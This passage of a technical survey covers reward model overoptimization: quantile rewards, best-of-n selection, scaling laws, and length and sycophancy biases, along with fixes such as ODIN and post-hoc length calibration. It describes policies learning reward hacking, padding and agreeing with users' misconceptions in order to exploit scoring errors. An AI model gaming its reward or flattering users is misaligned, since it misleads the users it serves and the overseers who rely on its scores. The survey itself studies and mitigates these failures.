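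The same study reports that calibration makes reward models more robust to spurious cues. The experimenters added "Sure" to the start of preferred answers in the helpfulness training data, then tested the reward models on pairs where the worse answer began with "Sure". Calibrated models picked the better answer more often than uncalibrated ones. Calibration can turn a difference in scores into a tie, but it cannot reverse the order of two answers to the same prompt. The improvement must therefore come from ties or from differences in how the models were fitted, so it is not evidence that using quantiles corrects errors in how a reward model ranks answers.

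### Ranks among the policy's own answers

GOPO and Pref-GRPO rank each answer against others from the current policy, so an answer's advantage depends on how common an exploit has become. If a group of eight late in training contains seven copies of D and one C, GOPO gives C an advantage of −2 and the copies of D an average of +0.29, so it keeps training the policy away from the last good answers. Fixed quantiles, once centered, give C −0.009 and D +0.001, a difference so small that the KL penalty can easily outweigh it.

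The optimum depends on which policy supplies the answers for comparison. Suppose the reward is the share of those answers that an answer beats, with ties counted as half, and β is 0.1. With the reference policy, D settles at 11% and the mean true reward is 1.57, while with the current policy, D settles at 68% and the mean true reward is −0.22. As weak answers disappear from the current policy, beating C matters more, and only D beats C, so D keeps the highest reward however common it becomes.

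Updating the reference has a similar effect, but more gradually. Some developers train in several rounds and use each round's policy as the reference for the next, and Matrenok and colleagues propose QRPO for such pipelines. In the four-answer example with β = 0.1 and ties counted as wins, D's share after each of five rounds would be 4%, 8%, 15%, 46% and 99%. Each round makes D more common in the new reference, which widens its lead over C in the next round.

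If the reference answers are fixed, then once the policy beats nearly all of them, the quantiles are all close to 1 and give little information about how to improve further.

### Estimating quantiles from a few answers

Developers can't compute a quantile exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of reference answers. Balashankar and colleagues give a general guarantee that, with K samples, all the estimates for a prompt are within √( log(2/δ) / (2K) ) of the true quantiles with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14. Guaranteeing a margin of 0.01, which is the size of D's lead over C, would take about 18,000 samples per prompt at the same confidence.

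In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) calculate the errors for samples of 30. A plain quantile estimate is right on average, with a standard error of √( q(1−q)/30 ), where q is the answer's true quantile. That is 0.09 for a median answer and 0.05 for one at the 90th percentile. To train models for the best of several attempts, their method applies a curve that rises steeply near the top, which magnifies errors among the best answers. With a curve designed for four attempts, the standard error is 2.6% of the reward's range at the median and 18% at the 90th percentile, where the estimates are also too high by an average of 4.4% of the range.

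Their calculation for the 99th percentile applies to C, which sits exactly there. In 74% of samples of 30, no answer scores above C, so C gets a quantile of 1, the same as D. This has the effect of capping each prompt's scores at the best score in its sample, and D's share stays below 5% however small β is. In the other 26% of samples, D appears at least once and ranks at least 1/30 ahead of C, more than three times its true lead. D then overtakes C once β falls below about 0.011. These errors do not average out, because developers draw the sample once and reuse it throughout training. A small sample therefore protects most prompts from a rare exploit and exposes the rest, and it hides a rare answer that is truly better just as often.

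Larger samples take longer to draw. Matrenok, Menet and their co-workers spent about half an hour drawing 30 answers per prompt, compared with 10 to 12 hours for a training run. In InfAlign, drawing 100 answers per prompt took about 29% of the total training time.

The November study also examines what happens when GRPO standardizes quantile rewards. This is harmless at the start of training, because the policy's quantiles are spread evenly on every prompt, so their standard deviation is about the same across prompts. Later the spreads differ. In a group of C's and a single D, dividing by the standard deviation turns D's lead of 0.01 back into a full-sized advantage. A developer who wants the protection of fixed quantiles should therefore center them without standardizing.

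## Best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy at all. In best-of-n, the reference policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. If m is any strictly increasing function, then

m( r(x,y₁) ) ≥ m( r(x,y₂) ) exactly when r(x,y₁) ≥ r(x,y₂)

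so the same answer comes out on top before and after the transformation. Adding a constant, rescaling, standardizing or applying a sigmoid changes nothing.

Best-of-n tests how well it works to use only the reward model's ranking, because errors in the scale of the scores cannot affect it. If the reward model orders all answers correctly, best-of-n returns the best of the n answers, and increasing n never lowers the mean true reward. So if a larger n makes the answers worse on average, the reward model must be ranking some answers incorrectly.

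In the four-answer example, best-of-n selects D whenever D appears in the sample, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It selects C if C appears and D does not, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ.

| n | D chosen | Mean model score | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.74 | 1.47 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.29 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.54 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 99% | 5.97 | −0.98 |

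The mean true reward peaks at n = 9. From n = 52 on, best-of-n does worse than returning a single random answer.

If an exploit makes up a small share p of the reference policy's answers, best-of-n selects it with probability of about 1 − exp(−pn). Training on fixed quantiles gives exploits a share of 1 − exp(−p/β), so best-of-n acts much like quantile training with β = 1/n.

The win rate predicted from the reward model's scores doesn't show when selection makes answers worse. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that a policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by a given reward, depends on that reward only through how it ranks answers. In the example, best-of-100 should beat a fresh reference answer 96% of the time by the reward model's ranking, but it does so 33% of the time by the true ranking.

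### A large reward model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, by best-of-n and by PPO, and tracked the score the large model gave its answers.

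If all the answers have different scores, best-of-n has a KL divergence from the reference policy of log n − (n−1)/n. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

The coefficient a sets the initial gain, and b sets how quickly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held up when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Over that range d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is smaller than it sounds.

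They also recentered and rescaled the small models' scores after the experiments, and noted that this does not affect best-of-n. So b measures only the harm that comes from the ranking. Larger reward models had a smaller b, and no strictly increasing transformation of a small model's scores could have produced that improvement.

Errors in the order of the scores don't always make the true reward decline. When the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, the true reward keeps rising with n, just as it keeps rising in KL-penalized training. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mostly from answers unlike those in the training data.

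PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n did to produce the same gain or the same damage. The two methods looked similar when the true reward was plotted against the small model's score instead of the KL divergence, although PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. Scale errors don't affect best-of-n, so this similarity suggests that they added little to the harm in the PPO runs. A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve the true reward at a given divergence.

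One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small reward model (12 million parameters), best-of-10 returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the large one at −0.34. With n = 30,000, the winner was a definition of a pothole. The large model scored it at 0.55, above the 0.48 it gave the sponge, so the large model is clearly an imperfect measure of answer quality too.

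A recent version used stronger models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth, trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels, and raised n to 8,192. The highest true reward that any n achieved grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. By that formula, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. (For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well and would put the figure at 150 million.)

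Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit of this form for a simplified case with independent, normally distributed true rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. Even picking the truly best of the compared answers that suit the prompt would gain only about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the share of answers that suit the prompt. The limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, so transforming the fitted scores cannot raise it.

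### How often the curve can turn

Whether a larger n eventually hurts depends on how the true reward changes along the reward model's ranking. Let Q(u) be the mean true reward of the answers at score quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes answers at the 99th percentile. The best of n answers has a quantile of u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which gives a mean true reward of

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, best-of-n is more likely to select a response from the top of the ranking. At n = 64, the selected response scores above the 99th percentile almost half the time.

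Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this representation to argue that V either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose a fifth kind of answer, E, has a model score of 7 and a true reward of 5, and makes up one in 10,000 reference answers, taken out of D's share. The mean true reward then changes direction twice. It rises to about 1.6, falls to −0.71 near n = 400 as selection shifts to D, and rises again toward 5 as selection shifts to E.

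*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct condition, with a theorem showing that V never has more turning points than Q. One more sample changes the result only if it outranks the current best, and averaging over these changes can smooth out a turn in Q but cannot create one. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds whenever Q turns at most once. Four shapes are then possible, depending on the direction of Q at each end of the ranking.

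| True reward among the lowest-scoring answers | True reward among the highest-scoring answers | Effect of a larger n |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Steady improvement |
| Rises with the score | Falls as the score rises | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls as the score rises | Rises with the score | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls as the score rises | Falls as the score rises | Decline from the start |

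The original four-answer example follows the second row, the usual pattern of overoptimization.

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in public data covering 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than the average answer, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, selection reduced correctness from the start. With Nemotron-340B, the largest of the three, best-of-32 was 7.6 percentage points less accurate than a random choice.

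So declines were rare in this range, but the range is short. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of answers would rarely show up with 32 samples, which include such an answer only about 3% of the time. At n = 5,000, it would affect most selections. A curve still rising at the largest n tested doesn't show what happens at larger n.

Selecting among an agent's possible actions can also be fairly safe. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to choose the agent's action from several candidates at each turn. A judge labeled 17 of 2,300 passing attempts as reward hacking, and selection did not significantly increase the rate of reward hacking.

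### Stopping earlier or choosing less greedily

Changes that preserve the order of the scores don't affect best-of-n selection, so a remedy has to limit the search, create ties, or use information other than the score.

The simplest way to limit optimization is to use a smaller n. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of answers that have both reward model scores and true rewards, perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. It converts the scores to quantiles and solves for the n at which V stops rising, which is 9 in the four-answer example. Gui and colleagues chose a maximum n on half of their data and tested it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, this raised correctness by about 9 points over best-of-32. Both methods need true rewards, which supply the information that the scores lack.

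HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. Between these extremes, soft best-of-n depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. At λ = 1, a copy of D is 55 times as likely to be picked as a copy of C in the same sample with raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with quantiles, which HedgeTune uses.

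Khalaf and colleagues tested these methods with reward models of 44 million parameters, again using a larger reward model to supply the true reward. In runs where the true reward declined at large n under ordinary best-of-n, a well-chosen λ kept it at its peak. In runs where the reward model always conflicted with the true reward, the best choice was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

They also propose best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a random Poisson variable. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its distribution stays within a KL divergence of about 0.007 of the KL-penalized optimum. They present it as a way to approximate RLHF with less compute. But it still returns the top-ranked answer in each set of samples, so it approximates training on quantiles rather than on raw scores, where the effect depends on the sizes of the scores.

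### Ties at the top

A cap changes which answer wins because it creates ties. If the code breaks ties at random, the winner is a random draw from the reference policy's answers in the tied group. With a cap at 2, D can therefore win at most 1 time in 21.

| n | True reward with no cap or a cap at 3 | True reward with a cap at 2 | True reward with a cap at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.30 |
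| 100 | 0.10 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| 500 | −0.98 | 1.86 | 1.30 |

A cap at 3 has no effect, because D still ranks first. With a cap at 2, additional samples stop doing harm. But as in training, the cap lowers the result on a prompt where D really is worth 6. Best-of-100 then averages 2.19 with the cap and 4.54 without it.

The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores makes a fixed cap hard to place, but a cap at a quantile avoids that difficulty. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at one by a different route. They measure a reward model's error by ε, the share of pairs of reference answers that it orders wrongly, which is about 2% in the four-answer example. They then bound how far the win rate of best-of-n can fall short of that of some better target policy. The bound has two parts:

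- a cost of exploitation, roughly n · ε · log(1/ε), which grows with n
- a cost of not having searched enough, which shrinks as n grows.

With the best n, best-of-n's win rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Any other method that only samples from the reference policy and uses the scores does no better in some cases. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal, but they measured the mean true reward instead of the win rate. The win rate ignores how bad a losing answer is, so a method with an optimal win rate can still occasionally give a disastrous answer.

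Best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors if n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. This is equivalent to capping the scores at the 1 − 1/M quantile and breaking ties at random. The loss from exploitation becomes M · ε, which does not depend on N, and the remaining sampling error shrinks as 1/N, so the guarantee only improves with more samples.

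The developer still has to choose M. Suppose A, B, C and D are classes of many distinct texts, and the developer draws many samples. With M = 5, the method picks from the top fifth of answers. D makes up 5% of that group, and the mean true reward is 1.85. With M = 10, D makes up 10% and the mean falls to 1.70. With M = 100, the top group is all D. A badly chosen M does as much harm as a badly chosen n, but once M is chosen well, drawing more samples is safe.

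### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Using a smaller n or capping the scores doesn't separate trustworthy high scores from untrustworthy ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tries to do this by training a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical answers from the policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from each answer's score before choosing the winner, so two answers with the same score can get different totals.

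They tested this with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
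|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination scores 9.6 points higher than the reward model at n = 512. A well-chosen limit on n could have recovered most of that gap, but it could not have raised the reward model's score above 79.3%. The combination's peak is 3.3 points higher than that, and this difference must come from the new information.

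On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty alone beat the combination, so adding the reward model's scores made the selection worse. It is also unclear whether the penalty detects faulty reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, even though it lacked the required final line, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing line probably made the solution look unfamiliar, so some of the improvement may come from favoring answers in the expected format. The penalty would also count against an unusual answer that is better, such as D on the prompt where it is worth 6.

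## Biases that are in the ranking itself

Many reward models favor long answers strongly enough to rank a padded answer above a better short one. Transformations that preserve the order of the scores do not change this ranking. A policy can easily learn to pad, because reference policies often write long answers. Methods that limit how much training can raise an answer's probability protect mainly against rare exploits, so they do less to prevent padding.

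### Answer length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) measured how much of the score gain in RLHF came from length alone. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (human judgments of answers to open questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and RLCD (synthetic preferences about dialogue). They then grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared average scores within each bin. Gains within a bin have little to do with length, and the table lists the rest of the gain as due to length.

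| Preference data | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of score gain due to length | Win rate over starting model, learned reward | Win rate over starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

The last column shows results from replacing the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The formula did about as well as the learned reward. The language models that judged the win rates may favor longer answers, but that can't fully explain this result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons.

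The data had only a mild bias toward length, with people or other labelers preferring the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.55 to 0.72. Standardizing the scores during training cut the WebGPT answers from 230 to 128 tokens. The score gain also shrank, and Singhal and colleagues report that length still accounted for most of it, much as before. One would expect this from a change that only weakens optimization.

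Later audits still find length bias, though its direction varies. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) found an average absolute rank correlation of 0.29 between score and length across 33 reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, pairing a wrong answer first with a correct one of about 170 words, then with the same correct answer padded to about 480 words. An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often either way, but none of the five did. An older model did better when the correct answer was padded, while several newer ones did worse. The developers of those newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

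### Lists, and errors that reward models share

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores can correct a ranking. Suppose five models agree on answers A, B and C, but one scores D at 6 and the other four correctly score it at −1. D's average is 0.4, which puts it below B and C. The average can reverse the mistaken model's ranking because the other four add information that its score lacks.

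Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles. The arbitrary constant C(x) does no harm when the scores are averaged, but their median or minimum is meaningless if each model has its own zero point. The researchers therefore added a small penalty during reward model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

The reward models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. They were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. In best-of-n selection of summaries, a single large reward model gave a win rate of 85.3% over the starting model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared its pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately.

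Reward model ensembles could not correct mistakes that all their members made. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members all extrapolate in the same way once the policy's answers no longer resemble the training data.

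(Log-sigmoid rewards also reduced the use of lists, but without reordering the answers.)

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that human labelers who work under the same conditions may also make correlated mistakes, and that the usual checks for agreement between labelers won't remove these mistakes.

### Agreement with the user

Models trained with RLHF tend to endorse what the user already believes, which is called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts that contained a misconception, sampled 64 answers to each that agreed with the misconception and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On a significant portion of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score.

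The effect on a lightly optimized policy follows from the formula for the optimum. If a share p of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, and these score g points higher on average than the rest, training raises the share by about

p · (1 − p) · g / β

With p = 50%, a gap of 1 point and β = 2, agreement rises to about 62%. A nonlinear transformation can shrink the gap, and can even reverse it if a few extreme scores caused it. But if the agreeing answers score higher at every percentile, the gap stays positive under every strictly increasing transformation.

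Labels can favor sycophancy even when the labeler is given a written rule against it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had language models choose between answers using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. When a reward model that assigns a weight to each behavior was fitted to the choices of Google's Gemma, it still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The paper's remedy is for the developer to require weights of zero or less for undesirable behaviors, whatever the labels imply.

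### Pairwise and absolute judgments

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily tone sways a judge. They had four open language models compare answers in pairs and also grade them separately from 1 to 7. They then rewrote the style of each pair's losing answer, without changing its facts or errors, and had the models judge again.

| Change to the losing answer | Verdicts that flipped, pairwise | Verdicts that flipped, separate grades |
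|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier and more complex | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More polite and accommodating | 34.9% | 9.7% |

This seems to conflict with the case for ranks, which assumes that judges order answers more reliably than they grade them, and with the translation study, in which Gemini ordered more pairs correctly when it saw the translations together. The likely explanation is that side-by-side comparison makes all differences easier to notice, including ones that don't matter. The translations differed in quality, whereas Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges answers that followed formatting instructions equally well. The separate grades for those answers were identical 85% to 93% of the time, but the pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases.

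A grader that barely distinguishes between answers would also produce few flips. However, when answers were graded separately, the better answer still scored higher than one that broke an instruction, even after the experimenters made the faulty answer more assertive. Pairwise accuracy dropped sharply in the same test, especially when the fault was small.

These percentages may not hold for trained reward models, because the judges were prompted language models. The result applies most directly to methods that train on pairwise verdicts, such as Pref-GRPO, and less to GOPO, which ranks separate scores. But most reward models learned from pairwise choices, so any preference for a confident tone in those choices becomes part of the ranking.

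### DPO: training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) offers a test of whether exploitation needs a separate scorer with badly scaled scores. It trains the policy directly on which answer won. The policy's own probabilities supply an implicit reward,

h(x,y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

and training minimizes −log σ( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) ), where y_w won and y_l lost.

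DPO lengthens answers too. In two datasets that Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, examined, the winning answers were only 5% and 8% longer than the losing ones on average. After DPO, a model with 2.8 billion parameters wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Their remedy adds a length term inside the loss:

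−log σ( h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l) + α·(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where |y| is the length in tokens. If the winner is longer, the new term already accounts for part of its victory, so the policy learns less from the pair. If the winner is shorter, the policy learns more. With this term, a model trained at a small β wrote answers no longer than those of a standard model trained at a large β, and won more often, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries.

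DPO also amplifies errors other than length. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, the win rate rose and then fell, as it does with reward models. With a small β, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Adding the length term did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

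Their explanation is that comparisons give no information about answers that never appear in them. Suppose the data contain two answers, each of which beat the other once, and the policy could also write a third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities, so it is just as low for a policy that almost always writes the third answer as for one that never does, provided both make the first two equally likely. Human choices record which answer was preferred but not by how much, so discarding the sizes of the scores cannot be enough to prevent overoptimization.

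### What can reverse a wrong ranking

If a reward model scores a worse answer above a better one, applying an increasing function to the scores keeps the answers in the wrong order, and capping the scores can at best produce a tie. Suppose the worse answer scores 5 and the better one 4. A function that decreases from 4 to 5 would put the better answer first, but it would also reverse every pair with these scores that the reward model had ranked correctly. Correcting only the wrong pairs requires information that the score doesn't contain.

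Length is one such piece of information. In the table, answers of about 100 tokens score 2 on average, and answers of about 400 tokens score 5. The corrected score is an answer's score minus the average for its length.

| Answer | Score | Average score at that length | Corrected score | True reward if the user wants a quick fact | True reward if the user wants a tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
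| Short (100 tokens) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Long (400 tokens) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If the two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 1, the raw scores make the long answer 2.7 times as likely as the short one, while the corrected scores make the short answer 7.4 times as likely as the long one. This change helps the user who wants a fact but hurts the one who wants a tutorial. Any correction based only on score and length has to treat both users the same way.

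### ODIN: a separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) separates length from quality while training the reward model. The network has two outputs, a quality score q and a length score l, and their sum has to predict the human choices. With the paper's default weights, the loss for a pair is roughly

−log σ( q(y_w) + l(y_w) − q(y_l) − l(y_l) ) + |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(l, length) + |w_q · w_l|

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, computed separately for winners and losers. These terms push the correlation between q and length toward zero and the correlation between l and length toward 1. The last term keeps the weight vectors of the two outputs, w_q and w_l, at right angles. The developer then discards l and trains the policy on q alone.

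| Measure on held-out human comparisons | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between score and length | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

When the shorter answer was better, the ordinary model ranked the pair correctly less than half the time, which is direct evidence that length bias produces order errors. ODIN reduced these errors but still ranked most such pairs incorrectly. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the pairs, and these accuracies imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model.

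This is compatible with a correlation near zero because each batch mixes answers to different prompts. The reward model can lower C(x) on prompts that attract long answers, which reduces the correlation across the batch without changing the ranking of any two answers to the same prompt.

ODIN still helped in training. In experiments that started from Vicuna-7B, GPT-4 judged policies trained on ODIN's quality score to be better than policies trained on ordinary scores when their answers had the same average length. This was true even though the ordinary runs could also use capped scores and length penalties and had a larger tuning budget. Human raters also favored the ODIN policies. Capping the scores helped PPO at some settings, but a tight cap hindered learning.

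However, ODIN did not prevent exploitation when Fu and colleagues compared rewards for chat training. Removing length from the score leaves every other error in place, and their policy trained on the raw score produced nonsense, not just overly long answers.

### Subtracting a fitted length effect

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model alone and corrects its scores afterward. Huang and colleagues assume that each score is the sum of a true part and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the bias by fitting a smooth curve r̂ to the scores of many answers as a function of length, then correct the difference between two answers:

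corrected difference = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) − ( r̂(|y₁|) − r̂(|y₂|) )

The example with the short and long answers uses this calculation. The curve comes from local regression, which gives more weight to answers of similar length, so the bias does not have to be linear in length. Fitting it to 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

Correcting scores with a curve fitted to length reduced the average rank correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while a fixed penalty per character only reduced it to 0.21. A version that combined the curve and the fixed penalty raised the 33 models' results by an average of 3.1 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Fitting the curve to the number of list items instead of length raised results by 1.9 points, so the method can also correct some formatting bias.

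Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose winners and losers for DPO. They evaluated the resulting models by length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate, a measure that favors methods that shorten answers. Compared with uncorrected scores, the corrected scores raised the win rate by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma-2-9B, though the fixed penalty produced most of the same gain.

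The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. If they are better, it subtracts real quality along with the bias. It also fits one curve across all prompts, so it can wrongly attribute differences in C(x) to length. Fein and colleagues similarly warn that corrections based on statistics pooled over prompts may not help in best-of-n, where all the answers respond to the same prompt.

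Their own method avoids pooling. They compare the reward model's internal activations on padded and concise versions of the same correct answers, and take the average difference as the direction p that represents padding. They then remove that component from every activation h before the model computes its score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

with p scaled to length 1. This reduced the biases related to length, to expressions of uncertainty and to the position of an answer, without a significant loss of accuracy. It did not work well for sycophancy, which apparently does not correspond to a single direction.

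Another approach retrains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) compresses each answer into a representation that keeps only what helps predict the human choice. This should remove incidental details, but on its own it is unlikely to remove information about length and flattery, because both help predict what people chose.

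### Corrections that move the bias

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

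A plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words. The reward model in this experiment was one of five that Fein and colleagues audited. The five models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. Dropping such admissions therefore saved tokens and probably also raised the score.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure computed on such a set can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it or makes the policy worse, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. The trained policy writes different answers, and the set contains no information about how the corrected model scores them. Also, a correction fitted to remove a bias on the set passes a test for that bias on the same set by construction.

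A review of 30 published methods for reducing biases in the ranking found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. It recommends optimizing against the corrected reward, by training or best-of-n, from at least two starting models, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers as well as their correctness.
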